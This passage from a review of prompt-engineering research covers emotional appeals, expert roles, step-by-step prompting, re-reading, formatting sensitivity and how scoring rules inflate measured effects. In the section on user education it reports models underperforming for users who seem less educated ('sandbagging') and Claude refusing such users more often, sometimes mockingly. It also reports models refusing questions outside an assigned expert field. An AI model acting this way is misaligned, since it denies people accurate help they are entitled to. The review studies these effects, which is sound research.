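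Paraphrasing the question itself lowered accuracy far more, by 1.3 to 7.8 points across all 24 combinations of model and emotion. Zhao and colleagues suggest that paraphrasing makes the questions less familiar to models. Faulty paraphrases are another possible cause. All four models did worst on the surprise version, losing 6.6 to 7.8 points, and similar losses would be expected if some rewritten questions no longer had the original answer.

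The team then varied the strength of the emotion on the medical questions, using "I am angry", "I am very angry" and "I am extremely angry" and the equivalents for the other five emotions. Accuracy changed only slightly, and stronger wording did not consistently lower it more. This fits Joshi and colleagues' result, but contrasts with the large drops that Dobariya and Kumar saw when they threatened two small models.

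Graduate students also wrote emotional sentences for 250 of the medical questions, 219 of which had an answer that the team could mark. Qwen3-14B scored about the same with these as with GPT-4o's sentences. The comparison is too small to show that it doesn't matter who writes the sentences. If the two kinds of sentence gave different results on a tenth of the questions, the test could reliably detect only a gap of about 6 points or more. The students' sentences were also often milder. To express disgust on one ethics question, a student wrote "I find this medical situation deeply troubling", while GPT-4o used the phrase "absolutely sick to my stomach".

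The effects were generally stable, but they varied more between models and emotions on SocialIQA, which asks about people's motives and reactions. No emotion was consistently best there, and the same one could help one model and hurt another. Zhao and colleagues suggest that emotional context matters most in tasks that already require reasoning about people. Questions about social situations may also have less clear-cut answers, so that any added sentence would change more of the models' responses. Testing an unemotional sentence of the same length would have helped to distinguish these explanations.

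### Choosing an emotion for each question

Zhao and colleagues argue that the averages hide a usable signal, because one emotion may help on some questions and another on others. They built EmotionRL, a small program that picks one of the six emotions for each question before the model answers it. It works in four steps:

1. The model answers every training question once under each of the six emotions, and each answer earns 1 if right and 0 if wrong.
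2. A separate, fixed program turns each question into a list of numbers that represents its meaning.
3. A small neural network learns to predict, from those numbers, which emotions lead to right answers.
4. For a new question, the network picks the emotion it rates highest, and the model answers once with that emotional sentence.

In the third step, each emotion gets a target weight proportional to e raised to the power of its reward. If only one emotion leads to a right answer, it gets 35% and the others get 13% each. If all six lead to right answers or all six lead to wrong ones, each gets a sixth and the network learns nothing from that question. On a benchmark like GSM8K, where models answer about 95% of questions correctly with or without emotion, the network can learn from only a few questions.

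Picking an emotion for each question could easily produce an illusory gain. If a model gets a question right half the time whatever the emotion, and researchers try all six emotions and keep the best result, the question will look solved 98% of the time (1 − 0.5⁶). Zhao and colleagues avoided this bias by training on each benchmark's official training questions, testing on separate ones, and choosing the emotion before seeing the answer.

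A second form of selection remains. The evaluation compared EmotionRL with no emotion and with the average of the six fixed emotions, and EmotionRL matched or beat that average on all five benchmarks tested. Suppose the six emotions change accuracy by −1, −1, −0.5, 0, 0 and +0.5 points, an average of −0.33. A program that picked the last emotion because it did best on the training questions, and then used it for every test question, would beat the average by 0.83 points without adapting the emotion to each question.

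The researchers did not report a comparison between EmotionRL and the single emotion that did best in training, used for every question. Without that comparison, the results don't show whether different questions benefit from different emotions, though they support the claim that EmotionRL avoids the losses caused by badly chosen ones. The researchers describe the gains as modest, and their text gives no numbers or confidence intervals for them. EmotionRL also cannot choose to add no emotion, which may be the best option for many questions.

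### Studies that still report gains

Some recent studies still report that encouragement helps. Patel, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Role of Emotional Stimuli and Intensity*, tested GPT-4o mini with expressions of joy, encouragement, anger and insecurity. They wrote 17 emotional prompts and had GPT-4o mini generate 415 more. They concluded that expressing positive emotions in prompts makes answers more accurate.

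The largest change was a relative gain of 2.2%, from 0.91 to 0.93, for encouraging prompts written by people. The score without an emotional prompt varied by twice as much, from 0.89 to 0.93, depending on which set of emotional prompts the team compared it with. Patel and colleagues acknowledge that they ran no significance tests and that small differences may mean nothing. They also used the same model to write most of the prompts, answer them and judge some of the results.

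Chen, Peng and colleagues (2025) offer better evidence for encouragement in *Boosting Self-Efficacy and Performance of Large Language Models via Verbal Efficacy Stimulations*, though only on older models. They wrote six encouraging, six provocative and six critical sentences and tested them on GPT-3.5, Llama 2 and Vicuna. On nine BIG-Bench Hard tasks, the encouraging sentences raised GPT-3.5's average accuracy from 56.6% to 60.0%. Here too, choosing the best sentence for each task would have more than doubled the gain, raising accuracy to 64.6%.

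One task accounts for about 40% of encouragement's average gain. It asks the model to keep track of seven objects as people swap them, and encouragement raised accuracy from 20.4% to 33.4%. But criticism raised it to 36.3% and provocation to 41.0%, so encouragement helped least of the three. On the other eight tasks, encouragement raised scores by an average of 2.2 points and criticism by 0.1, while provocation lowered them by 0.6. Encouragement improved GPT-3.5's score on all nine tasks, which would be unlikely if it had no effect, although the results are not fully independent because they share the same six sentences.

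Llama 2's results suggest that added sentences may also produce large gains simply by changing the form of a model's replies. Without an added sentence, it scored 2.4% on the object-tracking task. Guessing among seven options would give about 14%, so many of its replies were probably marked wrong because of their form. All three kinds of sentence raised its score to between 11% and 15%, which is close to guessing.

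Chen and colleagues also sorted the tasks by how well each model did without encouragement, and found larger gains on difficult tasks than on easy ones. They connect this with the psychological idea that people improve most on challenges somewhat beyond their comfort. Some of this pattern would appear even without such an effect, because easy tasks leave less room to improve, and a task that scored low by chance the first time is more likely to be classed as difficult and to score higher the second time. Their significance tests compare the 18 sentences only with one another, so they cannot show that any sentence works better than the plain prompt.

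Emotional language may affect writing more than accuracy. Bernays, Henriques Pereira and Menges (2026), in *How Human Is AI?*, had people use GPT-4o to draft a toy company's public statement about a faulty product and then ask twice for improvements. Participants either praised the model, blamed it, expressed anger or stayed neutral. Raters who did not know the hypotheses or the assigned tone scored the improvement out of 5. The average score was 3.70 for praise, 3.53 for anger, 3.32 for blame and 2.84 for neutral requests. Praise and anger differed significantly from neutral, but blame did not.

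The 131 people in the analysis wrote their own requests, which makes the experiment realistic but lets other things vary along with the emotion. Someone praising a draft may also mention what to keep, which is useful information for the next version. Bernays and colleagues adjusted for the length of the request but not for how specific it was. *Emotional Framing as a Control Channel*, presented at NeurIPS in 2025, controlled the wording more tightly by keeping the facts in each prompt the same while changing the tone, and graded the answers for depth, coherence and creativity as well as accuracy. In that study, neutral prompts were generally the most reliable, and supportive ones made the results more variable.

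## Expert roles and other prompting techniques in replication

Vaugrante and colleagues tested four techniques besides emotional appeals: asking a model to think step by step, giving it an expert role, describing the user's education, and repeating the question. The only significant gains they report came from repeating the question, in two of the six models.

### The design and what a failure can mean

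The team chose 150 questions by hand from each of five benchmarks: CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), StrategyQA (yes-or-no questions that require several facts), NumGLUE (arithmetic), ScienceQA (school science), and the Cognitive Reflection Tests (puzzles with a tempting wrong answer). They chose by hand because the published sets contain many faulty questions. In CommonsenseQA, 10.9% of questions had punctuation errors that a simple script could find.

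They ran GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus, Gemini 1.5 Pro and two sizes of Llama 3 at temperature 0 between 6 and 17 June 2024. Every prompt included an instruction to write the final answer after a marker. A script compared that answer with the answer key, GPT-4o judged the answers the script could not classify, and people double-checked the results.

| Technique | What it adds to the question | Average change in accuracy (points) | p |
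|---|---|---|---|
| Step by step | "Let's think step by step" | 0 | 0.80 |
| Expert role | A description of a skilled person for the model to play | +1 | 0.21 |
| Educated user | A short biography of a scientist | −1 | 0.20 |
| Uneducated user | A short biography of a man who left school in third grade | −1 | 0.27 |
| Re-reading | The question a second time | Significant gains for the two Llama 3 models, at most +2 for the others | below 0.001 for each Llama model |

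This was a replication under changed conditions. The team used other questions, mostly newer models, and in some cases their own wording. A technique that fails such a test may have failed for several reasons:

- The original finding was wrong.
- Newer models already do what the prompt asks for.
- The questions were too easy, or of a kind that the technique does not affect.
- There were too few questions to detect the effect.

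Whether 750 questions are enough depends on the size of the effect. The paper's statistics are consistent with a chi-squared test that treats the plain and modified prompts as if they were tested on separate questions. If a model gets about 75% right, that test can reliably detect a gap of about 14 points on one benchmark and 6 points on all five combined. A paired test could detect gaps of about 7 and 3 points if the wording switched one result in ten between right and wrong. The replication is therefore very unlikely to have missed a technique that doubles a score, but it could easily have missed one that adds two points.

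### Thinking step by step

In *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*, Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022) reported that adding "Let's think step by step" to questions raised the accuracy of OpenAI's text-davinci-002 from 17.7% to 78.7% on MultiArith, a set of arithmetic word problems, and from 10.4% to 40.7% on GSM8K. Google's PaLM improved by similar amounts. In the replication, the largest gain on any benchmark was 2.8 points, on NumGLUE (p = 0.18). The models had room to improve there, since the reported statistic implies an average accuracy of about 75%.

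The choice of questions partly explains this. Of the replication's 750 questions, 300 came from CommonsenseQA and StrategyQA. Kojima and colleagues had already found that step-by-step prompting lowered accuracy on CommonsenseQA, which tests everyday knowledge, from 68.8% to 64.6%. On StrategyQA, their result depended on how they asked for the final answer. With one phrasing, the plain prompt scored 12.7% and the step-by-step prompt 54.8%. With another, the scores were 54.3% and 52.3%. Guessing on yes-or-no questions would give about 50%, so the 12.7% probably reflects replies in the wrong form. *To CoT or not to CoT?* likewise concludes that step-by-step reasoning (usually called chain of thought, or "CoT") helps substantially only with mathematical, logical or algorithmic problems.

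The baselines also differed. Kojima and colleagues ended their plain prompt with words such as "The answer is", which push a model to answer at once. Vaugrante and colleagues let the model write text of any length before the answer marker. GPT-4o averaged 531 characters without a request to reason and 931 with one, and its accuracy hardly changed.

Later evidence supports the view that newer models already do what the prompt is meant to elicit. Pushkin, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Guidance Starts to Outperform CoT Prompting as LLMs Improve*, tested three small models on GSM8K with and without the phrase. It added 14.1 points for Llama 3.1 8B, a general-purpose model, but only 2.3 each for Qwen2.5 7B and Mathstral, which Mistral built for mathematics. In one example from the paper, Llama starts with a wrong answer and then tries to justify it, while Mathstral works through the problem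 unprompted.

The original finding was probably right for the models and arithmetic problems of 2022, and it can still hold for a model that tends to answer before reasoning. Vaugrante and colleagues suspect that developers now train models to reason by default. In their study, GPT-3.5 benefited more than GPT-4o, although neither gain was significant. One significant result was a loss of 11.3 points for Llama 3 70B on StrategyQA (p about 0.03), but the study tested 180 combinations of model, benchmark and prompt, so chance could easily produce such a result.

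Models have changed further since then. According to Anthropic's current guide, *Prompting best practices*, Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 always have hidden reasoning switched on. Testing the phrase on them would show whether it is still useful, but not whether it worked in 2022. Returning to the original model may also be impossible, because Vaugrante and colleagues point out that companies update models without giving details, so even a test on a model of the same name may not repeat the original conditions. They recommend reporting the model version and date of every experiment.

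### Reading the question twice

A language model processes text from left to right, so it processes the start of a question before it has seen the end. If the question is repeated, the model has already seen all of it when it processes the second copy. Xu, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Re-Reading Improves Reasoning in Large Language Models*, tested repeating the question on 14 datasets in 112 experiments. Vaugrante and colleagues criticise the paper for using only 112 tasks, but 112 is the number of experiments. The changes in the main results ranged from a gain of 11.0 points to a loss of 4.3. Vaugrante and colleagues put the average gain at between 2.5 and 2.9 points.

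In the replication, the statistics for Llama 3 8B and 70B correspond to gains of about 8 and 10 percentage points if those models got roughly 75% right. Both results would remain significant after a Bonferroni correction for all 36 combinations of model and prompt. None of the other four models gained more than 2 points. That does not contradict the original study, because the test would usually miss a true gain of under 3 points. Those four results most likely lacked significance because the test had too few questions.

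In a larger study, *Prompt Repetition Improves Non-Reasoning LLMs*, Leviathan, Kalman and Matias (2025) repeated the whole prompt for seven models, including GPT-4o, and compared the results question by question with McNemar's test. When they told the models not to reason, repetition did significantly better in 47 of 70 comparisons and significantly worse in none. The threshold was lenient (p < 0.1), but if repetition had no effect, chance would produce at most three or four significant results in each direction. Padding the prompt to the same length with full stops did not help, so length alone cannot explain the gain.

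Repetition helped more when the answer options came before the question, which fits the left-to-right explanation. It helped even more on a task the researchers designed to show the effect, finding the 25th name in a list of 50, where Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite's accuracy rose from 21.3% to 97.3%. But when they asked the models to think step by step, repetition helped in only 5 of 28 comparisons, hurt in one and made no significant difference in the rest. The researchers note that models often restate the question while reasoning anyway.

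Even without that complication, re-reading does not always help. *Asking Again and Again* (2024) reports that repeating the question neither improved nor worsened results on the factual question sets HotPotQA, SQuAD and Natural Questions. Re-reading therefore seems to have a real benefit, but one that depends on the model answering immediately, which fewer new models do.

### Describing the user's education

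Perez and colleagues reported in 2022 that models answered less accurately when the user seemed uneducated, a pattern they called sandbagging. Vaugrante and colleagues tested this by putting a biography before each question. One introduced Dr. Linda Johnson, a molecular biologist with a Stanford degree, and another introduced Leroy Jackson, who left school in third grade. Accuracy was about a point lower with either biography than with none, and 0.1 points higher with Leroy's than with Linda's.

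*LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users* (Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara, 2024) found the effect in GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 8B. The last two were also in the replication, so newer models cannot explain the disagreement. On TruthfulQA, which is designed to elicit common falsehoods, all three models were significantly less accurate when given a less educated user's biography than when given none. On 1,000 science exam questions, only Claude was clearly less accurate.

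The choice of questions best explains the replication's null result. Perez and colleagues had also used TruthfulQA, where a model that adapts to what the user might believe can repeat a popular misconception. Arithmetic problems have no such misconception to repeat. Refusals also contributed to the losses. Claude declined almost 11% of questions from less educated users who were not native English speakers, compared with 3.6% when given no biography, and sometimes did so in mocking language. Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that their biographies are caricatures, which may exaggerate the effect.

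### Expert roles and correct answers

The original claim for the best-known expert-role technique was that its answers were preferred to those from a plain prompt. In *ExpertPrompting*, Xu, Yang and colleagues (2023) had GPT-3.5 write a detailed description of the ideal expert for each request, such as a physicist specialising in atomic structure for a question about atoms, and then answer in that role. GPT-4 compared 500 pairs of answers and preferred the expert's answer 48.5% of the time and the plain prompt's answer 23% of the time.

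They did not check the answers against a key. The expert answers were also 28% longer, averaging 138 words against 108, and judge models often favour longer answers. Simply telling GPT-3.5 to imagine that it was an expert in the relevant field did not change the average length.

Vaugrante and colleagues measured accuracy instead and found a gain of 1 point (p = 0.21). Their text calls the improvement "significant", evidently a misprint for "no significant improvement". Their test may also have been weaker than the original method. The one expert prompt they print describes someone with good common sense who can "simplify complicated ideas", but names no profession or field.

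Researchers at the Wharton School, including Lennart Meincke and Ethan Mollick, published a more direct test in December 2025, the fourth report in the series that began with the "please" experiment. Knowledge at Wharton, the school's online publication, described it in 2026. The team gave six models nearly 200 doctoral-level questions and another 300 of similar difficulty, in science, engineering and law. They assigned the models the role of an expert in the right field, an expert in the wrong field, a layperson or a child.

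Expert roles gave no consistent gain in accuracy. The few improvements were small and limited to particular models, and matching the expert to the subject made little difference. Asking a model to answer as a toddler lowered accuracy in four of the six models. Models given the wrong kind of expertise sometimes refused to answer because the question lay outside their field, in some cases in more than 10 of 25 attempts. The test used about 500 questions, too few to rule out a gain of one or two percentage points. The questions were hard, so a ceiling effect probably does not explain the lack of improvement.

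These results conflict with some advice from developers. According to Knowledge at Wharton, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all encouraged users to assign roles. In late 2025 Anthropic still listed "Enhanced accuracy" first among the reasons to assign one. Its example was a software contract that Claude found unremarkable without a role but alarming when it was given the role of a company's chief lawyer. But in the prompt with the role, Anthropic also specified that the software was for the company's core data infrastructure and asked for a professional opinion. Either addition could have changed the answer. In its current guide, Anthropic recommends a role to focus Claude's "behavior and tone" and makes no claim about accuracy in that section.

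The strongest defence of expert roles is limited. *Principled Personas* (Luz de Araujo, Röttger and colleagues, 2025) tested nine open models on 27 tasks with 21,575 questions in all. Depending on the model and the type of expert, roles helped or made no significant difference on 78% to 100% of the tasks. The study counted no effect as a success because it required only that expertise not lower accuracy. Llama 3.1 70B improved on the most tasks, 37%, when each question came with its own moderately specialised expert. With very narrow experts, Gemma 2 27B did worse on 22% of the tasks and better on 11%.

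In the same experiments, telling a model its name or favourite colour, which should not matter, lowered accuracy by almost 30 points in the worst case. The team reports the worst result from each group of irrelevant details, which exaggerates the typical loss, just as choosing the best of eleven emotional sentences exaggerates the gain. But chance alone would not produce a drop that large.

In *Expert Personas Improve LLM Alignment but Damage Accuracy*, Hu, Rostami and Thomason (2026) suggest that findings conflict because they combine two kinds of task. They tested six small models. On MMLU, expert roles lowered accuracy from 71.6% to 68.0% with the shortest descriptions and to 66.3% with the longest. They suspect that a role shifts the model toward following instructions and away from recalling facts.

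Llama 3.1 8B scored 21.8% on the social science questions when given matched expert roles, down from 77.3% without a role. Guessing among four options would give 25%, so the role probably also changed the form of the replies or biased the model towards particular answer letters, which may be a simpler explanation for some of the loss.

On open-ended requests, Hu and colleagues found that expert roles received higher ratings in five of eight categories, including writing and extracting information from a text, and lower ones in coding, mathematics and the humanities. A judge model gave the ratings, and the margins around individual scores were often about as large as the gains. Averaged over all eight categories, matched experts did no better than a mixture of all twelve roles the team had written. The matched expert was not ahead by more than 0.04 on a ten-point scale in any of the five models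 compared. Any benefit from a role therefore seems to have little to do with its particular expertise.

Roles can change how a model behaves. When Hu and colleagues gave models the role of a "Safety Monitor", refusals of harmful requests on one benchmark rose from 53.2% to 70.9%. Meincke told Knowledge at Wharton that roles remain "immensely useful" for work where tone and presentation matter. *When Does Persona Prompting Actually Help?* (2026) compared answers to 1,140 open-ended questions with and without 38 expert roles. Roles worked best for requests for advice and in medicine and psychology, where careful framing and explanation of risks are part of a good answer. They also involved a trade-off between depth of expertise and clarity, so a reader who wants a plain explanation may be better off without an expert role.

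## Formatting effects and the scoring rules that enlarge them

In newer models, changing the tone, emotion or expert role in a prompt usually changes accuracy by a few percentage points at most. Studies of prompt layout have reported differences ten times as large from changing a colon or a capital letter. Much of that reported sensitivity comes from how researchers scored the answers. If models were that sensitive to layout, almost any tone effect could be due to incidental differences in punctuation.

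### Gaps of up to 76 points

The best-known study, *Quantifying Language Models' Sensitivity to Spurious Features in Prompt Design* (Sclar, Choi and colleagues, 2023), tested three sizes of Meta's Llama 2, two versions of the open model Falcon, and GPT-3.5 on 53 tasks with multiple-choice or fixed-label answers. Each prompt contained an instruction, one or five solved examples, and a new case. The team kept the wording the same and changed only the separator after a word such as "Passage", the spacing, the capitalization, and the numbering of options.

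With ten random layouts per task, the median gap between the best and the worst was 7.5 points, and the largest gap, for the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2, was 76. In one task, replacing two colons with spaces raised a Llama 2 model's accuracy from 4.3% to 82.6%. The model had to sort passages into four types of stereotype, so 4.3% is far below what guessing would give if the types were equally common. A model could score that low by giving the same rare answer to nearly every passage.

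A program called FormatSpread ran a wider search over 320 layouts. It tries each layout on small batches of questions and keeps returning to the ones that look best so far. It spends half its budget looking for the best layout and half looking for the worst. The median gap between the two was 17.1 points for the largest Llama 2, with a maximum of 88, and 6.4 points for GPT-3.5, with a maximum of 56.

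These figures compare the best and worst layouts, and the gap between them grows with the number of layouts tested. Two layouts picked at random usually differ much less. If scores follow a bell curve, the best and worst of ten layouts lie about 3.1 standard deviations apart on average. A gap of 7.5 points then implies a standard deviation of about 2.4 points and a typical difference of about 2.7 points between two layouts, which is still larger than most tone effects.

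Layout could also reverse comparisons between models. When one of the two larger Llama 2 models beat the other by at least two points in one layout, there was a 14% chance that the order would flip by at least as much in another. In 76% of those reversals, both results were significant on 1,000 questions by McNemar's test, which accounts for chance in the choice of questions but not in the choice of layout.

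In *The Butterfly Effect of Altering Prompts*, Salinas and Morstatter (2024) tested changes that ordinary users make to prompts, using GPT-3.5 and Llama 2 on 11,000 questions across eleven tasks, such as detecting sarcasm or toxic comments. Adding a single space at the start or end of the prompt changed more than 500 of GPT-3.5's answers, but its accuracy fell only from 78.6% to 78.5% or 78.4%, a net loss of about 11 to 22 correct answers. With greetings, thanks, or promised tips of $1 to $1,000, its accuracy was between 78.0% and 78.3%.

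Tipping affected the smallest Llama 2 far more. It scored 41.8% with the standard prompt, 52.6% with a promised $10 tip, and 35.3% with a statement that there would be no tip. The largest Llama 2 scored lower with every tip than with the standard prompt. For GPT-3.5, the output format had the largest effect. Its accuracy was 79.6% with no required format and 73.2% when answers had to be in comma-separated values.

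### How marking can create an effect

Rule-based scoring grades answers using fixed text patterns or the probabilities a model gives to the answer options. An LLM judge is a second language model that decides whether a reply means the same as the correct answer.

Suppose a model answers a share p of the questions correctly, and the scoring method rejects a share r of the right answers and accepts a share a of the wrong ones. The measured accuracy is then

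p × (1 − r) + (1 − p) × a.

If a scoring rule rejects a fraction r of right answers and accepts a fraction a of wrong ones, and both rates are the same for two wordings, the measured difference is the true difference multiplied by (1 − r − a), so marking errors shrink it. If r changes with the wording, marking errors can create a difference where none exists. For example, a model might be right 80% of the time under either of two prompts, and the rule might never accept a wrong answer but miss 2% of right answers when the prompt asks for a letter only and 15% when it invites a short explanation. The measured scores would be 78.4% and 68.0%, and a researcher would report a wording effect of more than ten points.

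Rules for checking answers often reject correct ones. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a review of 58 studies of automatic marking, found that this is their most common type of error. In one audit of 226,000 replies that a rule had rejected, 38.5% were correct, usually rejected because of differences in language, formatting or notation. In an example from *JudgeBench* (2024), the expected answer was "IIIII" and the model wrote "IIIIi", so the pattern found no match although the model had chosen the right option.

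Sclar and colleagues found that how sensitive models looked to formatting depended on the scoring rule. When a reply had to begin with the exact answer, 24% of single layout changes moved accuracy by at least five percentage points. When they instead compared the probabilities of the permitted answers, 11% did.

Probability scoring fails in a different way. The scorer picks whichever permitted option is most likely to be the next word, rather than letting the model write a reply. It does this even if the model was about to write something else. A model that would have begun its reply with "The answer is C" gives nearly all its probability to "The". The bare letters get very little, and A may get more than C.

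*Scoring the Wrong Question* (Guo, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) measured how little probability a model can give to the permitted answers. The prompt quoted a multiple-choice question and asked how many of 100 readers would get it right, with five numbers as the permitted answers. In one case, the open model Qwen3-4B was practically certain to write the letter A, because it was going to answer the quoted question first. The five numbers together had a probability of about five in a trillion, but the scorer still turned them into a forecast. Across three Qwen3 models, such forecasts were no better than chance. They improved when the team began the model's reply with "Out of 100 such readers, about", so that a number would come next.

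### Twelve templates marked in two ways

Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, asked how much of the reported prompt sensitivity comes from scoring. They tested four small open models (Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2 7B, Gemma 2 9B and Ministral 8B) and three commercial ones (GPT-4o mini, GPT-4.1 mini and Gemini 2.0 Flash). Three of their six benchmarks were multiple-choice: ARC-Challenge and OpenbookQA, which cover school science, and GPQA Diamond. The other three required written answers: NarrativeQA on stories, MATH on competition mathematics, and SimpleQA on short factual questions.

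GPT-4o paraphrased the original prompts into twelve templates per benchmark. Some multiple-choice templates labelled the options with letters and others with numbers. Five of the twelve required a set phrase in the reply, such as "The answer is [choice]." The models always picked the most likely next word.

The team scored the answers in two ways. The rule-based scoring used probabilities for the multiple-choice questions, word overlap for NarrativeQA and, for MATH, a program that recognises equivalent expressions. It did not cover SimpleQA. For the second scoring, Gemini 2.0 Flash received the question, the correct answer and the model's reply, and judged whether the reply matched the correct answer.

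For one NarrativeQA question, the correct answer is "50 years" and the model replies "Fifty years". The two answers share one of their two words, so precision and recall are both ½, and the F1 score is 2 × ½ × ½ / (½ + ½) = ½. The reply gets half credit because it spells out the number. A template that led a model to write numbers as words would therefore seem to lower its understanding of stories.

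On ARC-Challenge, Gemma 2's probability-scored accuracy ranged from 25%, which is chance, to 90% across templates, with a standard deviation of 28 points. With the judge, the standard deviation fell to 0.5 points. The paper also reports a 17-point range for the judged scores, which cannot be right, because twelve scores with that range must have a standard deviation of at least 3.5 points. A range of 1.7 points would fit.

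Model rankings also became steadier across templates. Hua and colleagues ranked the models under each template and measured the rankings' agreement with a correlation that is 1 for identical orders and about 0 for unrelated ones. The table also gives the share of questions on which human markers reached the same verdict under all twelve templates. The markers checked one model's answers to 50 questions per benchmark.

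| Benchmark | Ranking agreement, rule-based | Ranking agreement, judge | Same human verdict under all templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-Challenge | 0.30 | 0.92 | 86% |
| OpenbookQA | 0.42 | 0.74 | 80% |
| GPQA Diamond | 0.15 | 0.50 | 52% |
| NarrativeQA | 0.59 | 0.87 | 66% |
| MATH | 0.96 | 0.96 | 68% |
| SimpleQA | none | 0.81 | 88% |

Each row compares the same models under both methods: the four open models on the first three benchmarks, four models on NarrativeQA, and all seven on the last two. The judge's figure for GPQA is 0.90 with all seven models, but that is an easier test because a clear leader stays ahead under any template, and the commercial models were well ahead on ARC-Challenge and probably on GPQA too.

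Hua and colleagues also tested an older model, the chat version of Llama 2 7B. It averaged 37% with a standard deviation of 14 points under rule-based scoring, and 56% with a standard deviation of 1.8 points under the judge. Sclar and colleagues found some of their largest gaps in the Llama 2 family using rule-based scoring, so the scoring may well have inflated those gaps. But the two studies used different tasks and prompts, and nobody has shown how much of the 76-point gap would remain with a judge.

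### Is the sensitivity mostly an artefact?

Hua and colleagues conclude that prompt sensitivity is largely an artefact of evaluation. Their case is strong for average accuracy but weaker for individual answers. When people marked the GPQA answers, 48% of the questions still changed from right to wrong or back under at least one template.

The chance that a question's result changes at least once grows with the number of templates, so it helps to compare two at a time. The Fleiss' kappa of 0.67 for GPQA implies that switching between two templates changed whether the answer was right on about 15% of questions, if Gemma 2 got between 30% and 50% of them right. These changes mostly cancel in the average, as they did when the Wharton team compared "please" with "I order you". But when 15% of results change, reliably detecting a two-point effect takes about 2,900 questions by Kotawala's formula,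 and GPQA Diamond has 198.

The most dramatic numbers also come from a narrow comparison. Hua and colleagues used probability scoring only on the four small open models, and Qwen2 was already fairly steady under it. Probability scoring also differs from judging in more than how answers are marked, because a model that writes its reply may reason first. On MATH, where a program recognised equivalent expressions, rule-based scoring was as stable as the judge's. Careless scoring rules therefore explain the results better than rule-based scoring in general.

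Scores from a judge could also vary little because the judge misses real differences. If it accepted every reply, the scores would show no wording effects. Gupta and Joshi describe an LLM judge that accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones on 500 MATH problems. By the formula above, such a judge would halve the measured size of any true effect. Judges commonly err toward accepting wrong answers. In *SLMJury* (2026), such mistakes made up 60% to 65% of the errors of the three best small judges.

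Hua and colleagues' judge was much better than that. Its verdicts agreed closely with those of three human markers overall (Cohen's kappa of 0.92), but kappa was only 0.67 on NarrativeQA. The human markers agreed with one another about as poorly on that dataset, so its stories may be open to more than one interpretation.

A judge can also err more under one wording than another. *Synthetic Data Generation & Multi-Step RL for Reasoning & Tool Use* (2025) reports a hand check of 100 graded mathematics answers. GPT-4o was too strict, with a false-negative rate of 10%, and Gemma 2 27B was too lenient, with a false-positive rate of 15%. Every error involved units. A prompt that asks for "just the number" could remove the units from every reply, and with a strict judge the prompt would then appear to lower accuracy.

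Hua and colleagues' own data show a hint of such an interaction. On ARC-Challenge, the standard deviation for Gemini 2.0 Flash was 2.0 points when the same model served as judge and 0.5 when GPT-4o mini did. The wording of a judge's own prompt can also affect its verdicts. In *The Coin Flip Judge?* (Yagubyan, 2026), two small OpenAI models chose the better of two good answers, and rewording their instructions changed the majority verdict in 25% of cases. This test covered only ten questions, and choosing between two good answers is harder than checking one against a key.

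Still, a good LLM judge usually scores answers more accurately than crude pattern matching. In *EuroLLM-22B* (2026), pattern matching put Gemma 3 27B ahead of Qwen3 32B on MMLU, while both people and an LLM judge put Qwen3 ahead. When the required answer format is clear, the two methods nearly always agree. In *JudgeBench*, which used about 7,000 answers to MMLU-Pro questions, they agreed on 97.7% of GPT-4o's answers and 99.5% of Claude 3.5 Sonnet's. The rate of disagreement still differed between the two models by about two points, which is as large as many tone effects.

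Some newer benchmarks combine the methods. *The Linguistic Knowledge Benchmark* (2026) tries six patterns on each multiple-choice reply, sends only the replies that match none of them to a judge, and records which method produced each verdict. It leaves out replies that neither method can parse. That would be risky in a study of rudeness, because if an insult made a model refuse half the questions, leaving out the refusals would make the insult look harmless. Counting them as wrong, as Yin and colleagues did, mixes refusals with mistakes. Studies could avoid choosing between the two by reporting both scores and the number of refusals.

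Ordinary rewording has some effect even with a good judge, as it did in Messing's MMLU test. Judged scores on ARC-Challenge had standard deviations of roughly 0.5 to 2 points, depending on the model.

### Option order, labels and categories

Some effects of surface form do not depend on how answers are scored. Brucks and Toubia (2025), in *Prompt architecture induces methodological artifacts in large language models*, asked GPT-4 which of two sets, for example of five countries, was closer to a third. They drew the sets at random, so the model should not systematically favor either one. They posed each comparison in 32 versions, covering every combination of option order, label order, label type (letters or symbols), question wording ("closer" or "farther"), and whether the model was asked to explain its answer.

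GPT-4 picked the first option 63% of the time, and it picked the set labelled B over the set labelled C 74% of the time. When B came first, the question used the word "closer" and the prompt asked for no explanation, it picked B 92% of the time. In a second experiment, telling the model that the order and labels were random made almost no difference.

Taking the majority answer over all 32 versions removed the bias, bringing the choice between the two sets back to 50%. Brucks and Toubia report that it also made similarity judgements more accurate, which the 50% split alone would not show, since a coin flip would give the same split. Salinas and Morstatter saw a similar benefit when they combined GPT-3.5's answers across seven output formats. The combined answers reached 79.9% accuracy, slightly better than the best single format.

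When the options are random sets, a model has little basis for choosing between them, so position and labels can decide the answer. This bias probably matters less on benchmark questions the model can answer reliably and more on those where it would otherwise guess.

Çelebi and Penczynski (2026), in *Much Ado about Prompting*, found a related pattern in text classification. They had GPT-5.4, its smaller nano version and two sizes of Qwen 3.5 sort messages from economics experiments into categories such as promises and empty talk. A label counted as correct if it matched the one two human readers had agreed on. The models replied in a fixed data format, so a program could read the label without searching the text.

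The prompts contained either one-line definitions of the categories or the full instructions that the human readers had used. The team presented the same content in five layouts, from structured headings to plain text. With the full instructions, changing the layout made a significant difference in 2 of 48 comparisons. With the one-line definitions, it did so in 12, of which 8 were gains and 4 losses, half of them in the smallest Qwen model. Adding an expert role alone never made a significant difference with the full instructions.

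The prompt's content mattered much more than its formatting. On one task, grading the depth of strategic reasoning in a message, GPT-5.4's accuracy rose from 47.4% with the short definitions to 81.3% with the full instructions. A vague prompt leaves the meaning of the categories unclear, so small cues can change the model's answer.

The significance threshold was strict (p < 0.001 on McNemar's test), so the test could miss small effects. If a new layout switched a tenth of the answers between right and wrong, the gap in accuracy would have to be at least about 3 to 5 points, depending on the task, to be significant. A nonsignificant result here rules out swings as large as those in the older studies, but not the one- or two-point differences at issue in the tone debate.

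### Code, where a new wording can set a new problem

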